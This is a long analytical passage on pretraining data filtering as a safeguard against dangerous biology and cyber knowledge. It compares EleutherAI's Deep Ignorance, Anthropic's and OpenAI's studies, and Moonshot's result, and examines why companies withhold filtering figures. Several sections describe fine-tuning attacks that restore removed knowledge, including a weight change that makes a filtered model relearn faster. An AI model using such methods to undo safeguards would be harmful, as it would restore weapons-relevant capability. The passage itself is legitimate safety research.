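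Chance differences between training runs are harder to rule out. Each run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 graphics processors, and Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat any with another seed. Their error bars show how much the answers vary across eight versions of the prompt, not between models trained the same way. The team cited other research that found training surprisingly stable across seeds. A drop from 45 to 9 percent is probably too large to be chance, but chance might explain a rise from 45 to 51 percent.

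The team used other open data and models besides EleutherAI's checkpoint. DCLM supplied the web text, Ai2's Olmo 3 supplied the conversations for post-training, and Olmo models wrote some of the synthetic documents. The team acknowledged that it had not needed to build its own system for training across many processors or collect its own web corpus, and it thanked EleutherAI, Ai2, Hugging Face and the AI company Zyphra for making this kind of research easier to do. It also released its own models, data and tests.

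### Outside tests of Deep Ignorance

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) is the strongest published challenge to *Deep Ignorance* discussed here. It retests the claim that filtered models are slow to relearn dangerous biology because they lack the information. None of the researchers worked on the original study, although some have written other papers with members of its team.

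Their theoretical argument is that knowing nothing about a subject does not make a model slow to learn it. They give a tiny example. Suppose a model has one weight, a, and answers a question X, which is either +1 or −1, with aX. The right answer is X. If the model starts with a = 0, it always answers 0, so its answers carry no information about X. Training tries to reduce the error

L(a) = ½(a − 1)²

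The slope of this error at a = 0 is −1, so a single training step of size 1 moves the weight to a = 1, and the model then answers every question correctly. It had learned nothing before this step, but its structure already suited the task.

A language model trained on filtered data could learn the missing facts quickly, since the ordinary science in its training data may have prepared it well for them. How quickly it learns also depends on its exact weights, because different sets of weights can produce identical answers but respond differently to further training.

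Rosati and colleagues tested this on EleutherAI's strongly filtered and unfiltered models, training each on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps with three random seeds. Starting from the released weights, the filtered model learned more slowly, reaching 58.5 percent accuracy on the training examples compared with 68.9 percent for the unfiltered model. They then changed the filtered model's weights without using data or training and without altering its answers. After 293 steps of the same training, it reached 69.3 percent. When they made the opposite change to the unfiltered model, it learned more slowly than the filtered model had from its released weights.

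The team concluded from this that the tamper-resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is "simply" an artifact of how the weights represent the model, which goes further than the results. On examples not used in training, the unfiltered model scored 60.0 percent and the filtered model 45.3 percent. Changing the weights raised the filtered model's score to 54.0 percent, which closed more than half of the gap. The remaining 6 points are uncertain, because there were only three seeds and their results differed by several points.

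The comparison is also uneven, because the team sped up the filtered model but left the unfiltered one with its original weights. If the unfiltered model can be sped up too, some advantage from filtering may remain. The attack was also much shorter than EleutherAI's, at 293 steps compared with 10,000. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this number of steps, and say that filtering can still be useful. They plan to release their code when the paper is published, so other groups cannot yet repeat the test exactly.

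EleutherAI's finding that the filtered models lacked the targeted knowledge before any attack still holds, because this test gave no evidence against it. The filtered model also learned more slowly with its original weights, as EleutherAI had reported. But the test casts doubt on whether the missing information explains the slower learning, and whether it would hold back an attacker who first changes the weights. EleutherAI had warned that better attacks might recover more, and the attack in this test appears to be a better one.

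*DETER* (2026) tested tamper-resistance in a new setting, training models of up to 1 billion parameters from scratch and using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Besides filtering, it tried suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining by adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At every model size, this more than doubled resistance to later fine-tuning compared with filtering alone or an existing method for removing knowledge after training.

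This supports the broader idea that intervening in pretraining can make a model harder to tamper with, and suggests that a model can be made more resistant than one that has never seen the text. But anyone who wants to rely on suppression should also test whether it survives the kind of change Rosati's team made.

### The supply of fully open models

Outside researchers need a model's weights to retest it, and they also need its data and code to run new training experiments. Only a few organisations have released all three. Lambert's list of fully open models begins with BLOOM, which a large international collaboration released in July 2022. EleutherAI followed in April 2023 with Pythia, a set of models of different sizes designed for studying how models change with training and scale. Ai2 released the first OLMo in February 2024, OLMo 2 that November and Olmo 3 in November 2025.

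Researchers still use Pythia. Rosati and colleagues, for example, used a 160-million-parameter version to study how the order of training data affects relearning. But language models have changed a lot since 2023, so results from Pythia may not apply to newer designs.

In November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro to fill this gap. Its five models range from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and share an architecture and training recipe. Ai2 also published code, logs, test results, checkpoints from throughout training, and some shorter experiments with other architectures. Researchers can use these to follow an ability as it develops or compare design choices under matched conditions.

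Ai2 says its earlier open releases have helped independent researchers find problems that would have stayed hidden in closed systems. It gives four examples: unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge, the origins of a model's reasoning, and the reuse of human-written text. A researcher can find a gap in medical knowledge by questioning any model, but needs the training data to establish that a passage in its output came from a particular book. Ai2 has an interest in presenting its releases as useful, and its examples concern faults in finished models rather than tests of a pretraining intervention.

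The largest recent release came from IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi. CNA, a Singapore news outlet, reported in September 2026 that IFM had released six models under the name K2 Horizon, ranging from one for devices such as smartwatches to one with 375 billion parameters. The release includes weights, training data, code, methods and intermediate checkpoints. Eric Xing, IFM's founder, said that researchers could use them to retrace the models' development and reproduce the results. Few outside groups could afford to do this for the largest model, but examining its data and checkpoints costs much less.

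Releases like these are still unusual. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source. The analysis dates from August, before K2 Horizon appeared. Some fully open models do exist, and the same report praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing the weights, data and training code of a national model.

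Open weights are common. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models, had open weights in August 2026. But without the training data, outsiders can only retest open-weight models.

### How much openness helps when few can repeat the run

Benjamin Recht, a machine-learning researcher, argues that sharing everything makes research in a field faster and cheaper. In his blog essay *Public Intelligence*, he calls the process "frictionless reproducibility". Researchers publish their methods, code and data, and compete on shared benchmarks, so each group can build on the best work so far. His example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. He writes that at first only Google could train good ImageNet models, but less than a year later people could build them on a desktop computer. He considers it guaranteed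 that open development will make language models more efficient in the same way.

The ImageNet example depends on many people being able to change one part of the method, retrain the model and soon see whether it had improved. Pretraining research at the scale of *Deep Ignorance* does not yet work like this. Even with the data and code free to download, another group would still need roughly 20,000 H100-hours for each model like those in *Alignment Pretraining*.

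Releasing models can still reduce the cost of pretraining for later studies. Tice and colleagues avoided one long pretraining run by starting from EleutherAI's baseline, and the retests of the released models needed no pretraining. Without the published pair of models, Rosati's team would have had to train both before questioning the explanation for their tamper-resistance. This supports part of Recht's argument because later work became cheaper, but the saving came from reusing the models rather than from repeating the experiment.

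If EleutherAI's baseline happened to turn out unusually good or bad, every study that starts from it or compares against it will inherit the same error. Rerunning the training avoids this problem. Ten retests of one pair of models can measure the difference between those two models very precisely without showing how much of it would appear in another pair. Repeating the experiment at a smaller size would give some idea of the variation between runs, although that variation may change with size. The smallest Olmicro models are a more realistic starting point for this than a 7-billion-parameter model.

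Recht considers data a harder problem than computing. Companies have trained their models on copyrighted books, papers and images, some of them from pirated collections, and defend this as fair use. He wants the law to give open projects access to the same material as an "open corpus", and accepts that this would require rethinking copyright. Without such a corpus, even a well-funded outsider is limited in what they can learn about filtering. Public experiments mostly use public web text, such as DCLM. A company's corpus may contain far more books and technical material on a sensitive subject, so a filter that works on DCLM may miss more sensitive material in the company's corpus or remove more useful text.

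## What frontier developers have disclosed about filtering

Outsiders cannot inspect a large AI company's training corpus, so they depend on what the company publishes. Most of this information is in system cards and model cards, which developers release with a model to describe its training and safety tests. To judge a filter, a reader needs to know what the developer removed, how much, by what method, and with what effect, and whether the developer trained a baseline without the filter.

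### Statements about released models

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the company filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and reused the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. The passage on filtering does not explain how the filters work, how much text they removed or what effect they had. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from OpenAI, reports that the company also cut several biology datasets to about half their size.

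OpenAI's description of GPT-5's data, also from 2025, is more general. OpenAI wrote that it used its Moderation API, a service that flags harmful text, together with safety classifiers to keep out harmful or sensitive material, including sexual content involving minors.

Anthropic is even vaguer about its released models. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, it mentioned several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". Deduplication removes repeated text, which developers do for many reasons besides safety. Classification could mean sorting documents by quality, language or danger. An unofficial copy of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its models, has the same phrase for Claude Opus 4.7, released in 2026.

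The company has been much more specific about models it trained for research. The next part of this section covers *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which describes an Anthropic experiment with matched models.

Google has used labelling, at least in the past, and Chen and colleagues cite its PaLM 2 model as an example. They point out that a model trained this way still learns the harmful material, so a user may be able to draw it out. Wallace and colleagues cite two more recent open-weight models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, whose developers estimated possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates mostly reflect post-training and don't show whether either company filtered dangerous subjects from its corpus.

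A newer developer, Reflection AI, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. Beam has 501 billion parameters, uses 23 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI removed duplicate text to reduce memorisation, removed or redacted personal data, and filtered out "not safe for work" content. The company did not mention weapons. It plans to add "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" in future training, which suggests that Beam's data had no such filter.

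Reflection AI lists pretraining filtering among its safety measures, but its safety results are for the finished model, Beam. After extensive post-training, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests on the company's own tests, so the filter's contribution is unknown. The company did run a controlled comparison within post-training. It used the same data and recipe to train two sizes of the model that taught Beam safe behaviour, and the larger one refused harmless requests about half as often. It describes no such comparison for the pretraining filter.

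Beam also has a lot of knowledge that a biology filter might target. It scored 52 percent on a text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, compared with 21.1 percent for human experts.

The table summarises these statements. "Not stated" means that the developer did not give the information where it described the filtering.

| Developer and model | What was removed | Method | How much | Measured effect | Baseline run |
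|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Harmful content, especially on biosecurity; part of several biology datasets | CBRN filters from GPT-4o; downsampling | About half of several biology datasets; amount removed by the CBRN filters not stated | Biology scores similar to those of o4-mini, another OpenAI model | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | Harmful or sensitive content; personal information | Moderation API and classifiers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
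| Chen and colleagues, Anthropic research models (2025) | Text on CBRN weapons | Small fine-tuned classifier | Not stated | WMDP score down from 33.7% to 30.8%; no significant drop on harmless tests | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 (2025) | Duplicates; other categories not stated | "Deduplication and classification" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reflection AI, Beam (2026) | Duplicates, personal data, "not safe for work" content | Automated filtering | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

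EleutherAI was nearly right when it complained in August 2025 that developers left out such details. OpenAI's paper from the same month gives a rough figure for how much was filtered out of some datasets and compares the result roughly with another model, but it gives no precise measure of the filter's effect. Anthropic's later study describes a method and reports its measured effect, but only for research models, and it doesn't give the amount filtered out.

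The complaint still applies to the 2026 descriptions of Beam's safety filter and of Claude Opus 4.7's data. No developer reported an effect measured against a matched baseline for any of the released models in the table.

### Anthropic's filtering study

Anthropic published the study by Chen and colleagues on 19 August 2025. The team first needed a classifier that could recognise text on CBRN weapons and was cheap enough to run on a whole pretraining corpus. They compared several approaches:

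- They fine-tuned a small language model, much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.
- They gave a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, written rules about harmful CBRN content and prompted it to flag text that broke them. They tried two versions of the rules.
- They compared how well two language models predicted each document, after specialising one of them in harmful CBRN text. If the specialised model did much better, they counted the document as harmful.
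- They trained FastText, a simple and very cheap classifier, to score documents by their individual words and pairs of neighbouring words.
- They searched for names from a list of sensitive CBRN terms and measured how densely these appeared in each document.

The team had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce the harmless documents. A version of Sonnet that does not refuse requests answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. The team then calculated an F1 score for all the classifiers except the name search:

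F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is precision, the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and R is recall, the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. Prompted Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small model.

An F1 score alone does not show how much harmful text a filter misses. With an F1 of 0.94, recall could be anywhere from about 0.89 to 1, depending on the precision. These scores also come from documents that a single model wrote in answer to test questions, and such documents may be easier to classify than real web pages.

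The pretraining results suggest that this was a problem. The team trained models on data filtered in three ways: with the small classifier alone, with the classifier and the name search, and with the classifier followed by prompted Sonnet. Adding the name search brought no consistent improvement. Adding Sonnet, which had done best on the generated documents, produced a model that scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than the unfiltered model. The researchers suspected that real pretraining documents differed too much from the generated ones, and that harm is hard to define in a prompt. They chose the small classifier alone. They also read a sample of the documents it flagged and found that these matched what they wanted to remove, which is evidence of good precision but not of good recall.

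For each comparison, Anthropic trained one model on unfiltered data and another on filtered data. It drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. The harmful test consisted of multiple-choice questions from WMDP. The harmless tests covered general knowledge, chemistry and biology, mathematics, prose and code. For multiple-choice tests, the team calculated how much of the model's advantage over random guessing remained after filtering:

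score = (accuracy with filter − 25) / (accuracy without filter − 25)

At the filter setting that Anthropic selected, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 to 5.8 points, which is the "33 percent relative" reduction that Anthropic reported. No test of harmless capabilities showed a significant drop at this setting, although mathematics results rose at some settings and fell at others.

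The absolute drop was 2.9 percentage points. By the same formula, EleutherAI's strong filter removed 46 percent of its baseline's advantage on the full WMDP-Bio test. The models, filters and questions differ, so this comparison does not show that EleutherAI's filter is better.

Anthropic's unfiltered model had little knowledge to begin with. Its score of 33.7 percent is well below what always picking the longest answer would get on WMDP-Bio. Filtering can't remove knowledge a model would never have acquired, so the effect might be larger in a better-trained model. It might also be smaller, if that model could infer the missing facts from the remaining text. The team also appears to have chosen the filter setting using the same results it reported, which can exaggerate the effect because the best-looking setting may have scored best partly by chance.

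Chen and colleagues described the model's size only as "medium". They did not report its parameter count, the number of training tokens, the share of data the filter removed or the classifier's recall on real documents. Each WMDP score has a margin of 0.4 points, but they did not explain whether this includes variation between training runs. They also did not say whether any released Claude model used the filter. They left for future work attacks that fine-tune the model or supply information in the prompt.

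Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, later gave a less favourable account on X. He wrote that the company had considered filtering as a safeguard against chemical and biological weapons and decided it was not the right fit. He said that removing only the most directly relevant text had fairly small effects, and that broader filtering had mixed results. He thought an effective filter would probably have to remove so much chemistry and biology that the model would become much less useful for science.

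Wei gave no figures, so his account is hard to compare with the study. The two may describe the same result, since 2.9 points is a small drop in absolute terms but a third of the model's advantage over guessing. He may also have had later, unpublished experiments in mind. O'Brien replied by asking how sophisticated the filter was, whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, what kind of tests it had used, and whether it had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

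### OpenAI's result

O'Brien wrote that the positive findings were hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative results, but he did not specify which results he meant. The most likely candidate is a short passage in the gpt-oss paper by Wallace and colleagues, because it concerns biology filtering and came out in the same month as the two positive studies.

The paper is mainly about how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone fine-tuned it for harm, and only one paragraph and one chart cover the effect of filtering. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests of science and mathematics. OpenAI had not reduced the biology data for o4-mini in the same way, so the researchers expected it to do better on biology. They trained o4-mini not to refuse requests, using the same data as for gpt-oss, so that refusals would not distort the comparison.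 The two models performed about equally well on biology, and the researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

This is much weaker evidence than a comparison with a baseline run, because other differences between the two models could hide an effect of filtering. For instance, the gpt-oss training data focused on science and technology, which could have made up for some of the missing biology text.

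It is also unclear whether the comparison tests the CBRN filters. Wallace and colleagues mention only one difference in data, the halving of the biology datasets, and do not say whether OpenAI also used the GPT-4o filters on the data for o4-mini. If it did, the comparison shows only the effect of halving those datasets. Even that change may have been smaller than the chart's caption suggests. The caption describes gpt-oss as having half as much biology data, but the main text says only that OpenAI halved "several" datasets. Other parts of the corpus, such as general web text, could still have contained plenty of biology.

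The paper's attacks on gpt-oss do not settle the matter either. The researchers trained the model to answer biology questions and search the web, but not on the documents that the filters had removed. They acknowledged that doing so might have increased its abilities further. It would also have been a useful test of the filters, because a large gain would suggest that the model had lacked the information. The researchers suggested that an attacker might not gain much quickly from extra training on biology text, but they based this on the comparison with o4-mini.

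### Possible explanations for the conflict

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI left more of the relevant text in its corpus. EleutherAI's strong filter discarded every document that its blocklist flagged, while halving a dataset leaves half of it for the model to learn from. Suppose that a fact appears in k documents and that a filter catches each of them independently with probability r. The chance that it removes all of them is

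rᵏ

If OpenAI halved its datasets by discarding documents at random, a fact that appeared in five documents would disappear completely only about 3 percent of the time. Real documents aren't independent in this way, and a model may need to see a fact several times to learn it, but the calculation shows why halving the data may have little effect. To test this explanation, outsiders would need to know how much biology text the CBRN filters removed from the gpt-oss corpus, how much remained, and how much o4-mini's corpus contained.

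The filters may also differ in recall. If five documents contain a fact, then by the same formula a filter with a recall of 0.9 would have a 59 percent chance of removing all five, and one with a recall of 0.98 would have a 90 percent chance. EleutherAI's blocklist reached a recall of 0.98 in a trial. OpenAI has not published the recall of its CBRN filters, and Anthropic's F1 score was measured on generated text.

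*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studied removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, found that labelling errors make filtering less effective. But with enough pretraining compute, even low-quality classifiers could work very well if the researchers lowered the threshold for removal. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also discards more harmless text. The most useful figure would therefore be each filter's recall on a sample of the real corpus, at the threshold the company used.

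Model size and the amount of training may also matter. The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion parameters and trained on trillions of tokens, far more than EleutherAI's models, although it uses only 5.1 billion parameters for each token. A model with more capacity and training might learn a fact from fewer mentions, or infer it from related facts. Anthropic could help test this by publishing the size of its "medium" model and the number of tokens it trained on. Results for the same filter at several model sizes would be better evidence.

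The tests also differed. EleutherAI and Anthropic used WMDP's factual questions, while OpenAI's biology tests included finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For one of OpenAI's tests, TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote questions about procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. A model has to answer these questions mostly from general knowledge of laboratory work, which a filter for weapons-related text is supposed to leave intact. The released gpt-oss model did significantly better on this test than the other open-weight models in the comparison. If Anthropic tested its matched models on similar questions, the scores would show whether its filter affects more than factual recall. Outsiders can test gpt-oss on WMDP, but they have no unfiltered version to compare it with.

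Some of the missing knowledge may have returned later in training. After pretraining, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason about a wide range of subjects, including science. EleutherAI filtered its annealing data too and did no formal instruction tuning, so its models had fewer chances to pick up the missing material. OpenAI could check this explanation by testing gpt-oss on biology before and after post-training. A sharp rise from a low score would suggest that the filter had worked at first. A high score before post-training would rule the explanation out.

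The conflict may also come entirely from the lack of a proper baseline. If an unfiltered gpt-oss would have scored well above o4-mini on biology, equal scores would mean that filtering had worked. To find out, OpenAI would have to train gpt-oss again without the filters and with the full biology datasets. The original run for the 120b model took 2.1 million H100-hours, about a hundred times as many as each model in *Alignment Pretraining*. The 20b model took almost ten times fewer, so a baseline at that size would need much less compute.

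## Why developers keep filtering results to themselves

Outsiders could resolve part of the conflict between the published results if the companies released a few more numbers. According to EleutherAI, companies withhold them because publishing would help competitors and expose the companies to copyright lawsuits. Companies may also worry that details of a filter could help someone looking for dangerous information, or that a disappointing result could embarrass a company that presents filtering as a safeguard. They seldom explain these omissions, so the evidence for each motive comes mostly from how they treat other research and what they argue in court.

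### Competition

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, made the fullest public argument for keeping training data secret in a lawsuit. It sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, a California law that since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI described its datasets and how it uses them as trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

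According to the law firm Goodwin's (2026) summary of the complaint, developers invest heavily in finding good sources that their competitors are not using. A competitor that learned of those sources could collect the same data without paying for the search. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI later argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

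The lawsuit concerns training data in general, so its relevance to safety filters is an inference. But a full report on a filtering experiment would reveal more than a list of sources would. EleutherAI had to explain how much scientific text it used, how long it trained its models and how their scores changed when it removed documents. Each such comparison requires at least one training run, and a competitor can learn the result from the paper without doing the run. If a company showed that it could drop 8 percent of its documents with almost no loss on general tests, its rivals would learn something about which data matter, even if they had no interest in biology.

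In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found xAI's claims too abstract (PPC Land, 2026). The company had acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap, and it had not claimed that its own were unique, unusually large, or cleaned in a distinctive way. This was an early ruling, and xAI may still produce more specific evidence.

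A safety filter is not an obvious trade secret. EleutherAI has published the design of its filter, which is a word search followed by a small classifier. A competitor would probably learn more from the model's size and the number of training tokens, which Chen and colleagues left out of Anthropic's filtering study. Competition could explain those omissions, but it explains less well why they also left out the share of the data that the filter removed.

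In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, and its sources said the changes were meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

DeepMind's new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. One told the newspaper they could not imagine the company releasing the papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, if it had written them now. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the passages that report these details. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to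 publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026).

All of this comes from a single newspaper investigation, and none of it concerns a study of filtering. An embargo also only delays a paper. The reports do show that a large developer weighs competitive harm before it lets researchers publish, but not whether DeepMind would count a study of a safety filter as strategic.

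### Copyright

Someone who sues an AI company for copyright infringement has to show that the company copied particular works, and a detailed description of the training corpus can supply the evidence. Recht points out in *Public Intelligence* that companies' use of pirated libraries came to light through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. He adds that companies have admitted to using copyrighted material in their own papers. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to worry about what its researchers publish.

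Two California cases show the legal risk of using copyrighted books for training. In June 2025, a federal judge held that Anthropic's use of books for training was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with the authors. Also in June 2025, another judge ruled that Meta's training on copyrighted books was fair use. The thirteen authors who had sued Meta asked in June 2026 for permission to appeal, arguing that courts had already reached different conclusions on the question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

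In the Anthropic case, the company paid more for how it had obtained its copies than for training on them. A paper could reveal how a company obtained its data by naming the collections the company filtered or by printing examples of removed documents. EleutherAI could publish such examples because its data came from public datasets.

Most of the figures that outsiders want would not identify any book in the training data. A company could report that its filter removed, say, 3 percent of all documents, caught 95 percent of the sensitive ones in a hand-checked sample and lowered a biology score by 10 points. Fear of lawsuits is a good explanation for why companies don't release their corpora, which prevents outsiders from training a baseline, but it doesn't explain why they leave out summary figures.

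If a developer published a filter that could find specialised biology text among hundreds of millions of documents, it would have a harder time arguing that it cannot find and remove one publisher's books. This is speculation, but that risk would give a company's lawyers a reason to object even to a paper that describes only the filter.

### Hazardous information

Of the four arguments, only the hazard argument is based on the public's interest as well as the company's. A filter for dangerous biology produces a list of the small fraction of documents in an enormous corpus that matter, so anyone who obtained the list would not have to search for them.

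O'Brien and his co-authors expected a shortage of good training material to hold attackers back. The documents that filtering removes are that material, already collected by the people who know best what the model lacks. An attacker who obtained them could fine-tune the model on them or put them in its prompt.

Keeping the list private may not be enough. Much of the text in a training corpus comes from the public web, so someone who had the filter could run it on a public collection and find many of the same documents. A modest organisation could run this search. EleutherAI reports in a footnote that its full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, which is roughly 2,900 GPU-hours. By this argument, a developer should also withhold the blocklist, the trained classifier and the instructions it used for labelling documents.

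Test results can be hazardous too. Suppose a company reported that its filter had removed most of a model's knowledge about one group of pathogens but little of its knowledge about another. An attacker with access to the model would know which questions were worth asking, and the company could not take the information back once others had copied it. Better public understanding of filtering helps many researchers a little, but a single successful attack could kill a great many people. A cautious developer might reasonably decide to publish only what it is confident is harmless.

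However, researchers can study filtering on harmless stand-in knowledge, as EleutherAI did with WMDP-Bio, and publish the method and its measured effects while keeping the removed documents private. EleutherAI pointed out that it introduced no new kinds of attack, and that its models are less capable than other open models of similar size, so an attacker would gain little from using them.

Most of the figures missing from company reports are not hazardous either. The share of the corpus a filter removes, its recall on a hand-checked sample and the overall difference from a baseline don't identify any document or pathogen. The objection about exposed gaps applies to detailed results for a model the public can use. A company can avoid the problem by reporting a single overall score, or by testing a research model it never releases, as Anthropic did.

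The danger of releasing the list of removed documents also depends on how precise the filter is. EleutherAI's blocklist flagged about 8 percent of the more than 400 million documents it processed, or over 30 million. Many of these were harmless, so an attacker would still have a lot of sorting to do. A more precise filter would produce a shorter list that is more useful to an attacker. Improving filters therefore strengthens the case for keeping the removed documents secret, but adds no reason to hide the summary figures.

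Even partial secrecy makes filtering harder to evaluate. If outsiders can't read the removed documents, they can't check how many were harmless. Success with stand-in knowledge also does not prove that a filter would work on real weapons knowledge, which may appear in different kinds of documents. Controlled access, like that for WMDP's sensitive papers, would solve some of these problems. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute could privately examine a sample of a company's removed documents and publish only the error rate.

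O'Brien has since raised a different worry about publishing safety research. He hopes to write about *Deep Ignorance* as a case study in how to avoid well-intentioned research that does more harm than good. He is concerned about the overly favourable picture of filtering described earlier, not about the paper giving attackers useful information. He fears that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution, and thinks developers should be investing in the science of stronger protections.

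Openness carries this risk, but secrecy would not remove it. A company that keeps its failed tests private can leave an even more favourable impression, because readers have no details to check its claims against. O'Brien regrets his paper's emphasis, but readers could form their own view only because the paper included the unfavourable results.

### Reputation and liability

If a company tells the public that filtering makes its model safer, and its own study then finds that the filter has little effect, critics could quote the study against the company. If someone later used the model to cause harm, a claimant might also cite the study as evidence that the company had known the safeguard was weak. A company that says only that it filtered its data gets some credit for caution without giving critics a number to quote. The vague wording in many system cards is consistent with this motive,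 although concern about competition would also explain it.

The evidence on reputation again comes from the reports about DeepMind. Nolan, citing the *Financial Times*, writes that the restrictions made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in the company's products. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had held back work in which Google's models performed worse, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A paper on a competitor's flaws would not have embarrassed Google directly, so the company may also have wanted to avoid public disputes. The liability motive is more speculative, because these reports do not mention it.

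In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI reported a result that people can quote in opposite ways. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model whose weights it planned to release by 4 November, and said it had removed data related to cyberattacks from the training data. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

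A supporter of filtering could point out that the share of the test the model failed had doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent. A critic could point out that the model still passed four-fifths of the test and did better than Moonshot's previous model. A company that expects the critic's reading may prefer not to publish the numbers.

Moonshot's comparison is also limited as evidence about pretraining, because its two scores measure the combined effect of changes at two stages. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed the material from its midtraining data and from its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises after pretraining. Nobody outside the company had verified the scores at the time of the announcement. Even so, Moonshot published a comparison with and without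 its safeguard for a model it intended to release, which none of the developers discussed in the previous section did.

### Why some results come out anyway

Companies must also have reasons to disclose, since OpenAI and Anthropic, like Moonshot, have published information that these motives would seem to discourage. OpenAI reported that its filtering had brought no easy gains. Anthropic published an experiment with matched models, and Jerry Wei later publicly described the company's doubts about filtering.

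Keeping results private may make recruitment harder, because many scientists want to publish their work. Zeki Data, which tracks the movement of technical staff, found that DeepMind was hiring about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers suggested to Nolan that the stricter publication rules had weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, but then had to build products.

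The timing fits, but current and former staff also mentioned large pay offers from competitors, poor morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. A quarter of those who left in the previous year went to Anthropic and another 14 percent to OpenAI. Both companies keep most of their pretraining methods private, so freedom to publish is unlikely to explain those moves. If recruitment does encourage disclosure, the effect on pretraining research seems small.

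Companies may also want to influence rules and standards. O'Brien and his co-authors wrote that they meant *Deep Ignorance* to support the development of standards for managing the risks of open-weight models. A company could have the same aim, since regulators often borrow from existing methods. Moonshot made its announcement about a week after China proposed export controls on AI that generates malware, while the draft was still open for comment. Judging by the timing, the company may have hoped to protect its freedom to release weights by showing that it could limit a model's hacking ability.

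A third reason is that developers who publicly commit to safety need evidence to support that commitment. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and the test scores supported its claim that it had acted on this aim. OpenAI had to show that gpt-oss, whose weights it could never recall, was safe to release. In its paper, OpenAI relied mainly on attempts to make the model as dangerous as possible, so it lost little by admitting that filtering had not helped much.

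These reasons leave much unexplained. OpenAI and Anthropic compete in the same market and face similar lawsuits, yet only Anthropic published a controlled experiment, and it used research models rather than Claude. Anthropic also left out what share of the data its filter removed, though that figure would not obviously have helped a competitor, plaintiff or attacker. The omission may have been an oversight.

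A company may have no result to withhold. OpenAI, for instance, did not do a baseline run for gpt-oss. Researchers may also have done a small experiment and never found time to write it up. Outsiders cannot distinguish either case from a company deliberately withholding its results.

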